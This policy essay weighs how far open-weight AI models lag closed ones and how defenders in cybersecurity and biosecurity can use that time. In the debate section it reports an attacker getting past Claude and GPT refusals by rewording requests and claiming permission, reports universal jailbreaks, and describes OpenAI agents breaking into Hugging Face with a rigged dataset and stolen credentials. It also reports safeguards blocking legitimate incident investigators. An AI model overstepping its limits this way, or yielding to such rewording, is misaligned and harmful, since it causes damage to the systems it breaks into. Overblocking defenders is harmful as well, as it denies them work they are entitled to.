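Automatic updates shorten the patch gap for every flaw, whoever finds it. They suit browsers, phones and office computers, where a faulty update is usually just a nuisance. But jyn recommends keeping the most critical systems off the internet and updating them frequently in person, because an attacker who captures a remote update system can reach every machine on it. Where disconnection isn't feasible, jyn advises frequent, signed and tested updates.

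Network separation limits how far an intruder can get. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of three internal barriers, a single attempt reaches the most valuable systems 12.5% of the time. But AI makes it easy to try repeatedly, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 74% of the time. Barriers therefore protect much better when somebody is watching for failed attempts and can shut the intruder out.

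Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of the mistakes in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These mistakes account for roughly two-thirds of the published flaws with CVE numbers (the standard public identifiers) on Anthropic's dashboard. The rest include some of the worst, such as a way to log in to the chat software Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented. Rewriting old programs takes years, so the quickest gain is to stop writing new ones in C and C++.

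Developers can also remove a whole class of attack without switching programming languages. After researchers escaped Firefox's protections several times by the same route, Mozilla redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing the bugs one by one. Mozilla later had AI models attack Firefox and saw them try that route many times and fail. Mozilla had finished the redesign before those models existed, without needing to forecast what they would be able to do.

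Tested recovery works against any attack that destroys data or stops machines. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whichever flaw the attackers used, if it has practised doing so and knows how long it takes. jyn suggests rehearsing a restart from a complete shutdown. Backups can't undo the theft of patients' records, so hospitals still need the other measures.

Funding maintainers addresses the longest queue. Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits for using models and $4 million in donations, so up to 25 times as much went to the step that was already cheap. Donations from the public don't make up the difference. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that its sponsorship scheme supports more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations and that the latest $10 million took five months to raise, which is less than $30 a month each on average. A salary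 for someone who reviews reports and ships fixes would be useful at any lag, and should start well before the next wave of reports because a new maintainer needs time to learn the code.

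## Preparing for biological misuse without a warning

Mozilla can send a security fix to every copy of Firefox within days, but a government can't protect people from a new virus that quickly once a model turns out to be dangerous. Factories have to make masks, air filters and vaccine doses, and people have to wear, install or receive them. Nobody has a good measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology, so planners also can't assume a lag of several months.

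### Whether attackers have a lasting advantage

Biological misuse worries Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than any other kind. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that a disease spreads on its own, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, most of the damage happens before their response takes effect.

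Amodei also argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon usually have long training, a career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill strangers at random rarely have the skill or the discipline to acquire it. He fears that a model able to guide an untrained person through weeks or months of work would enable the second group to make such a weapon.

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he called defence a "multi-year operational task in the best case" and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines. That example only partly supports him. Regulators authorised the first vaccine seven months after the government announced the programme in May 2020. "Multi-year" is a fair description of protecting a population, though, since it took until about the start of 2022 for half the world's people to have a full course.

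Amodei accepts that better technology could shift the balance towards defenders. Until then, he expects safeguards on AI models to be the main protection. Users can remove those safeguards from an open-weight model. So if he is right about the attacker's advantage, physical defences, which are slow to put in place, matter most when open-weight models reach the frontier, the case with the least warning.

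### What still stands in an attacker's way

The rarity of past biological attacks is somewhat reassuring. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. The deadliest in modern America, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. With so few cases, though, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else held attackers back.

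An attacker also needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work unnoticed and a way to cause harm with what they produce. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained members, killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, far fewer than it had intended, because it handled the release badly. Most tests of AI models cover laboratory work but not this kind of planning, so they may miss some of the help a model could give.

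Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people who could attack may not want to. A biological attack is slow and indiscriminate, and it may infect the attacker. He would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. His reply is that the motive has to arise only once. If N people have the ability and each has a chance p of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

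1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that p, the chance that a capable person attempts an attack in a given year, is one in ten million. With a million capable people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10% a year, and with ten million it is about 63%. The risk of an attempt therefore grows as ability spreads, even if the motive stays extremely rare. Both the rate and the numbers of people are invented, and most attempts would fail. The result also depends heavily on p, which nobody can estimate well from so few attacks.

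Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise treats the lone attacker who starts an epidemic as one narrow danger among several, and recommends analysing misuse by states separately. American intelligence agencies believe several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. These groups already have laboratories and trained staff, so a model could save them time or fill a gap in their expertise.

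### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

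The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts: finish the three central tasks | 27% | 12% |
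| Finished the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI and five without it finished the central tasks, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. But the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

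That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the central tasks. Amodei reports that Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025 suggested perhaps a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success in some areas. The trial's results are consistent with a doubling but not a tripling, although the trial and Anthropic may have measured quite different work.

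The participants' behaviour helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what skilled technique or a healthy cell looks like. For the hardest design task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not recognise the mistake. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

AI helps far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Better interfaces could therefore help people more,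 even if the models stopped improving.

### What the trial can say about later models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They tested beginners, whereas a skilled person can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Newer models also make fewer mistakes of the kind that hindered the participants. By November 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the general score of a Claude model released that September, so anyone can now download a model with much greater general ability than those in the trial.

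In other ways, participants in the trial had an easier task than an attacker would. They were given a laboratory and materials, some of the work was simplified, and they never had to use the product of one task in the next. Hands-on work will probably remain difficult even if the exact percentages change, though a model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes might make it easier.

Results from trials like this also arrive too late to be the signal for starting a defence. Hong and colleagues ran their first session on June 26, 2025 and dated their paper February 18, 2026, 237 days later. That is longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking. If the lag in biology is similar, an open-weight model with the same ability as those tested could be public before the results were. A government can use such trials to decide how much to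 spend on standing defences but should not wait for a trial before buying them.

### The latest assessments

Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published in September.

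MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the tests Anthropic relied on most may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging how much the model helps with chemical weapons.

Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2, its November model, to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the biology and chemistry work teams produced with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

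Anthropic blocks general users from much of what these models could do in biology, but an open-weight model of equal ability would have no such protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score matches that of Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. This is a strong reason to test whether Kimi has also reached CB-1, though it doesn't show that it has.

Refusals by closed models also prevent less misuse when another model will answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) recounts that when Claude refused one group tied to a military research institute, the group took its request to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic didn't name that model or say whether it answered. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George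 Mason University, told Gounder that the diseases involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He said that linking the work to a weapons programme would take much more context, such as the researchers' publications and funding.

Safeguards on closed models also have gaps. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

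### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Those that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, screening is an "avoid" measure because it denies the attacker a key resource. It works whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if they used none.

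DNA screening coverage is poor. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2023, President Biden ordered that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, starting in April 2025. President Trump revoked that order and issued his own, which would have extended the requirement to other buyers, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening. Transformer found that American law did not require anyone to screen at that time, and in September Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in federal rules.

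Companies can add screening software fairly quickly, but a law requiring it takes longer. Biden's rule was due to start 18 months after the order and never took effect. A government that waited for an alarming model before drafting a law would probably act far too late.

Screening can also fail. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours about a test in which researchers got altered versions of a dangerous sequence past companies that follow industry best practice. Companies can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere unless they share records. Even so, screening makes an attacker's job harder. Anthropic tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and none could reliably design DNA that both worked and escaped screening. Screening software will need the same regular retesting against new models, including open-weight ones.

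### Noticing an unknown disease early

Most disease monitoring tests for specific pathogens. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, has tracked the COVID-19 virus in sewage since 2020 with tests specific to that virus. To find an unexpected disease, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything new or increasing quickly. The samples can come from sewage, aircraft waste or volunteers' swabs, and nobody has to predict what an attacker will choose.

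If an outbreak starts with one person and infections double every four days, a system that detects it at 1,000 infections does so after ten doublings, or about 40 days. One that detects it at 100 infections takes about 27 days. Making the system ten times as sensitive therefore gains about 13 days, and more if the disease spreads more slowly.

A city that already samples its sewage could probably add broad sequencing within months, while a national network with trained analysts would take longer. The main technical weakness is false alarms, which a sensitive system raises often because sewage is full of harmless microbes, including many that scientists have never catalogued. An early signal is also useless unless an agency is ready to act on it. The United States has become less able to respond because the Trump administration laid off nearly 25% of the health department's staff in 2025 and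 greatly reduced what the CDC can do.

### Protective equipment

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air a person breathes, work against any airborne disease, even one that nobody has identified yet. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts exposure to a tenth. Planners can start by supplying people who must leave home to keep others alive, such as nurses, grid operators and food distributors. Reusable rubber respirators suit these workers because each one can replace hundreds of disposable masks.

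Protective equipment stored near the people who need it can reach them within days. Making it after an outbreak begins takes months, and in 2020 many hospitals ran short within weeks. California has since required hospitals to keep a three-month supply, but that amount is based on normal use and would run out much sooner in a pandemic.

Respirators protect only people who wear them correctly, and many people will not do that for a whole shift or at home. Straps and seals also decay in storage, so somebody has to pay for replacements even in years without an outbreak.

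### Cleaner indoor air

Buildings can reduce infection without asking anything of the people inside. Ventilation brings in outdoor air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes. In a well-mixed room where an infected person releases E infectious particles an hour, the concentration settles at

C = E / (λV),

where V is the room's volume and λ is the number of times an hour that the system replaces or cleans all of its air. Raising λ from two to six cuts the concentration to a third. If a person's chance of infection during a long meeting was 30%, it falls to about 11%, using the standard assumption that the chance is 1 − e^(−dose).

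Portable air filters only need to be plugged in, so a school that already has them in storage can use them the same day. Refitting the ventilation in a country's buildings would take many years, and is cheapest when done as part of other renovation. ASHRAE, the engineering society behind much of America's ventilation practice, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but compliance is voluntary unless a building code adopts it.

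Far-UVC, ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, could quickly clean the air in occupied rooms. Amodei lists it as an area for research investment. The lamps can produce ozone, and there is less evidence on the effects of decades of exposure than a government would want before installing them in every classroom. Air cleaning also does little to protect two people talking face to face, or to stop a disease that spreads by touch or food.

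Clean air reduces colds and influenza every winter, so a government can justify paying for it even if it thinks a biological attack is very unlikely.

### Vaccines in eleven months or in 100 days

A vaccine platform is a tested way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the disease changes. With mRNA vaccines, developers change the genetic instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were developed about ten times faster than a typical vaccine. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* says they were ten times faster than any other vaccine in history, but the mumps vaccine of the 1960s took only about four years.

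Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine 335 days later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days from when a new threat is recognised. The G7 endorsed that goal in 2021.

Suppose that work on the right vaccine begins on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and that an attack comes on the day an open-weight model matches it:

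| Lag | At the COVID-19 pace (335 days) | With the 100-day goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 122 days late | 113 days early |
| 93 days | 242 days late | 7 days late |
| Zero | 335 days late | 100 days late |

The table makes vaccines look faster than they would be, because authorisation comes before most people get a dose. A larger flaw is that it assumes defenders know which vaccine to make. A test can show that a model helps with dangerous biology, but not which disease an attacker will choose. Work on a vaccine for a new disease can't start until somebody finds the disease, and the vaccine then arrives 100 or 335 days later whether the lag was seven months or zero.

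A government can use a lag to prepare its vaccine platform by keeping factories staffed, agreeing on trial designs with regulators, and taking prototype vaccines for the main families of viruses through early safety trials. This takes years, so it has to be a standing defence. The United States has been cutting back instead. In August 2025, its health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

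Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late against a fast-spreading disease that nothing else had slowed. Belfer Center researchers note that the COVID-19 virus had reached nearly every country by March 2020, about nine months before America first authorised a vaccine. If monitoring caught an outbreak at 1,000 infections and they kept doubling every four days, the disease would run out of people to infect within 100 days. If respirators, cleaner air and reduced contact stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be about a million infections by day 100. With a doubling time of 20 days, there would be about 32,000. Real outbreaks don't grow so regularly, but a country that can already slow the spread of a disease gains far more from a fast vaccine than one that can't.

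## Weighing the arguments for and against relying on the gap

Defences against hacking and disease take months or years to build, and people disagree about whether to hold open-weight models behind closed ones in the meantime. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 approached the American frontier, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how companies that build or use open models organised to prevent restrictions.

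### The industry letter

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Microsoft posted the text as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories' argument comes to this:

- Open weights let organisations use advanced AI cheaply, control their own data and avoid depending on a few suppliers.
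- Closed models are not safe in themselves. Intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see.
- Defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and open weights provide them.
- Many outside testers will find and fix more problems than one company can, as happened with open-source software.
- Governments should therefore avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

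The claim about cost and control is hard to dispute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who did not sign, agrees with it. AISI adds that a provider can't alter or discontinue a model that users have already downloaded, and that some safety research requires the weights.

In June, customers of closed models faced disruptions that would not have affected anyone running downloaded weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it quietly switched requests that looked like distillation to an older model, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on June 11. A day later, Amazon told White House officials about a way past Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Lawfare reported that the administration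 also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model and lifted the restrictions on both companies only at the end of the month.

But these benefits don't require open-weight models to be at the frontier. A hospital can keep its records private with a four-month-old model. The signatories themselves advise organisations to reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper ones for everything else. A lag of a few months does little harm to most users, though it hurts those who need the best model and can't afford the closed one.

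The signatories are also right that closed models' safeguards fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That is a good reason to distrust a plan that relies on closed models alone, but it doesn't make open models safer, because no one can repair a copy on a criminal's computer the way xAI and Google can repair their own services.

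For the same reason, the comparison with open-source software is weak. Fixing a flaw in a web server works because the people in danger install the fix themselves. If researchers discover that a model is good at writing malware, the attacker would have to install the safer version, and will keep the old one instead.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's response to the July attack. OpenAI's agents uploaded a rigged dataset to Hugging Face, ran their own code on one of its servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions, which the company's staff wanted to analyse with the help of AI models.

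According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the investigators first tried commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. None of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials left the company.

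Perrigo writes that, by Hugging Face's account, it could only detect the intrusion by using a Chinese open-weight model. But in its own disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that its monitoring system, which uses a language model the company doesn't name, had already raised the alarm, and that it then used GLM-5.2 to help work out what had happened. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

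Three days after the letter, Nvidia and dozens of other companies used the case to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, which will build open tools for cyber defence. They argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines lose time when speed matters most. The case supports this argument, but it doesn't show that defenders need an open model at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but it was still good enough to analyse an attack by some of OpenAI's most capable agents.

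Closed developers can offer a partial substitute by approving investigators in advance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tells companies to get that approval and practise before an incident, while Hugging Face recommends having a downloaded model ready. The downloaded model protects confidentiality better. In this case, a victim using OpenAI's service would have sent its stolen passwords to the company whose agents had stolen them.

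### Whether attackers adapt faster than defenders

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. He concludes that developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

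Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers and powerful computers, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could do the same. Attackers can also use the same model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Such refusals hinder criminals, but they would also hinder the next company in Hugging Face's position.

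Delangue and Papadatos could both be right, because Delangue is describing a defence that is already running and Papadatos the time before it is. Suppose that attackers can use a new model at once, while hospitals need m months to set up the matching defence. Until then there are a extra successful attacks a month, and afterwards there are b fewer than before the model existed. The hospitals come out ahead only after the defence has run for

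a × m / b

months. With ten extra attacks a month, five fewer afterwards and six months of setting up (all invented), hospitals suffer 60 extra attacks and need another year to make up for them. If they had started four months before the model arrived, they would suffer 20 and need four months. This kind of bookkeeping makes sense for stolen files. It makes much less sense for a pandemic, where later savings don't bring anyone back.

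The evidence on speed mostly favours Papadatos. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox, which updates itself, as close to the best case for defenders, yet it took a median of 19 days to deliver a published fix. On the other side, Brockman reports in *The Defender's Window* that an OpenAI model inspected his personal website, found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. But his site is a few static pages, and he didn't need a manufacturer's permission to change them.

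### Who stands to profit

Regulatory capture means companies shape rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios. Lawfare repeats a claim by an Axios source "close to the Trump administration" that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and the companies are unnamed, so the claim is weak evidence against any one of them.

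Amodei denies seeking a ban, but acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI and Anthropic could also profit from selling defences against AI-enabled hacking. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was defending its $852 billion valuation to investors when Brockman published his warning, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

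The letter's signatories have just as much at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips people need to run downloaded models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers for the same purpose, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they get for free.

Some companies take positions against their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI, which both earn their money mainly from closed models, held back at first but signed within days. Motives are a reason to check claims more carefully, and most claims in this dispute can be checked.

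### The case for treating the gap as essential

No single advocate makes the whole argument for relying on the gap, but the pieces fit together:

- Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards.
- Some capabilities help attackers more than defenders, at least until the defenders have prepared.
- Closed models have these capabilities first, and their developers notice.
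- Defenders can use the months before open models catch up.
- Those months are therefore worth protecting.

In his July 27 statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei supports the points about irreversibility and the attacker's advantage. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology.

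He doesn't conclude that governments should ban open models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Such a government could train its model in secret, in which case a lag between closed and open models would give no warning.

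Anthropic's public position has not been entirely consistent. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier. In October, Guillaume Princen, the company's international chief, told Bloomberg TV that they carry more risk "by definition" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). Amodei's position is easier to defend because, although irreversible release makes a dangerous model worse, many open models can't do anything dangerous.

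AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. Most organisations don't have that access. Even after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, only about 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through it. Everyone else could prepare only by using weaker models, installing fixes that others had made, or improving their ordinary security.

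In an August post, Brockman wrote that he expected an open-weight model due at the end of the month to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the real-world hacking ability of its own models. This is a problem for relying on the gap, because a closed developer that misjudges its own model gives defenders no warning, however far behind the open models are. At the end of July, OpenAI had broken up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and spread its work among other teams, though The Next Web notes that the order of events doesn't prove a connection.

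Irreversibility is the best-supported part of this argument, and the letter's signatories concede it. The weakest part is the assumption that defenders use the time. Mozilla did so, but CISA's deadline for federal agencies came months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and in November most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix.

### Toner's alternative to nonproliferation

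Toner agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't reliably stop them today. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict, permanent effort to keep dangerous models out of people's hands can help.

Her reason is that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so governments can realistically track the newest models but not every model good enough for a terrorist. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

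This is a strong argument against permanent restriction, but not against delay, and Toner favours delaying open release to lengthen the adaptation buffer. She finds that some supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want little more than that. Her plan depends on the buffer being long enough. She admits that it may not be, especially if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive together, in which case she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

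### The costs of extraordinary intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also favour resilience, but they worry more than Toner about what governments would do to keep models scarce. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

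The White House's export controls on Fable and Mythos in June had all three of these features. Officials acted in response to a jailbreak rather than an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, including vetted defenders, and the executive branch acted alone. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on the scale and consider chip export controls a modest step.

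Opponents of restrictions fear that modest steps would lead to larger ones. Since developers elsewhere can match the frontier within months, a government serious about keeping frontier models scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Opponents recall that the American government once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Opponents also argue that one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat the whole system of restrictions.

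Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with unusual inputs until something breaks, as evidence that society can cope. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human could, and although anyone can download them, they became mainly a tool for defenders. The parallel is useful but incomplete, because an expert usually has to turn a fuzzer's finding into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 can do much of that work itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Today, schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

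Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, resilience should be the priority. But those months can matter a great deal for resilience. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 hospitals, a lag of six months instead of three cut total exposure by seven-eighths. Their plan also needs a government that can pass laws, fund repairs and coordinate many agencies, and they admit that the American government isn't known for this.

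### Uren's claim that limits on closed models are moot

The security writer Tom Uren goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 26, 2026), where he calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files, including his CV. He was not very skilled, and his instructions were often vague. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission, and carried on. Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate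 testing without knowing more about the user. He thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model small enough to run locally.

Uren is probably right that limits on closed models achieve little against ordinary break-ins, but it was too early to call them "moot" for the most advanced skills. A month after he wrote, Kimi K3 still couldn't complete a single browser attack on ExploitBench, though the leading closed models often could. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore kept an unusual ability away from most attackers until GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in August.

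### What happens to each argument at zero lag

The letter's case for open weights doesn't depend on the gap, and in one respect it is stronger without it. A water company not invited into Glasswing would get the best available model on the same day as Microsoft. Attackers would get it that day too, so the outcome would depend on who could use it faster.

Without the gap, Amodei's points about irreversibility and the attacker's advantage in biology would matter more than ever, but the months to prepare would be gone. His remaining options would be testing before release, which he says would have to be global to work, and measures that slow the building of dangerous models. AISI's preparation time would be zero by definition. Most of Brockman's practical advice would still be useful, because a company can use models it already has to search its internet-facing systems and clear its backlog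 of known flaws.

Toner's plan is weakened the most because it depends on having a buffer. As she suggests, a clear forecast could still provide a buffer before any model showed the capability. Without such a forecast, her plan is no different from general preparation for threats that nobody has yet identified.

The resilience Kapoor and Narayanan recommend needs no warning, but it helps only where people can build defences in advance. Governments can start screening DNA orders now, and hospitals can rehearse working without their computers, but nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown disease. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative exists. By that standard, a temporary restriction is easier to justify where no defence could be ready in time, provided it would work.

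Uren's argument is strongest here, because he asks governments to prepare for a world with almost no lag. In that world, safeguards on a closed model would mainly inconvenience defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about what happens in the first months after a model with a dangerous ability can be downloaded. The release of GLM-5.3 provided a test. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that little had changed since the release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), posted 66 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert mostly stood by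 his view but was "nervous about it". He now expects an expensive period of turbulence and regrets not defining "fine" more precisely.

The record so far supports neither side's boldest claims. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". No disaster had followed GLM-5.3 by the end of October, though the people who respond to computer break-ins were reportedly strained. Disclosed flaws are ambiguous evidence, since defenders find them too. Lambert notes that even the theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October is a poor indicator of new harm, because the industry has a long history of hacks.

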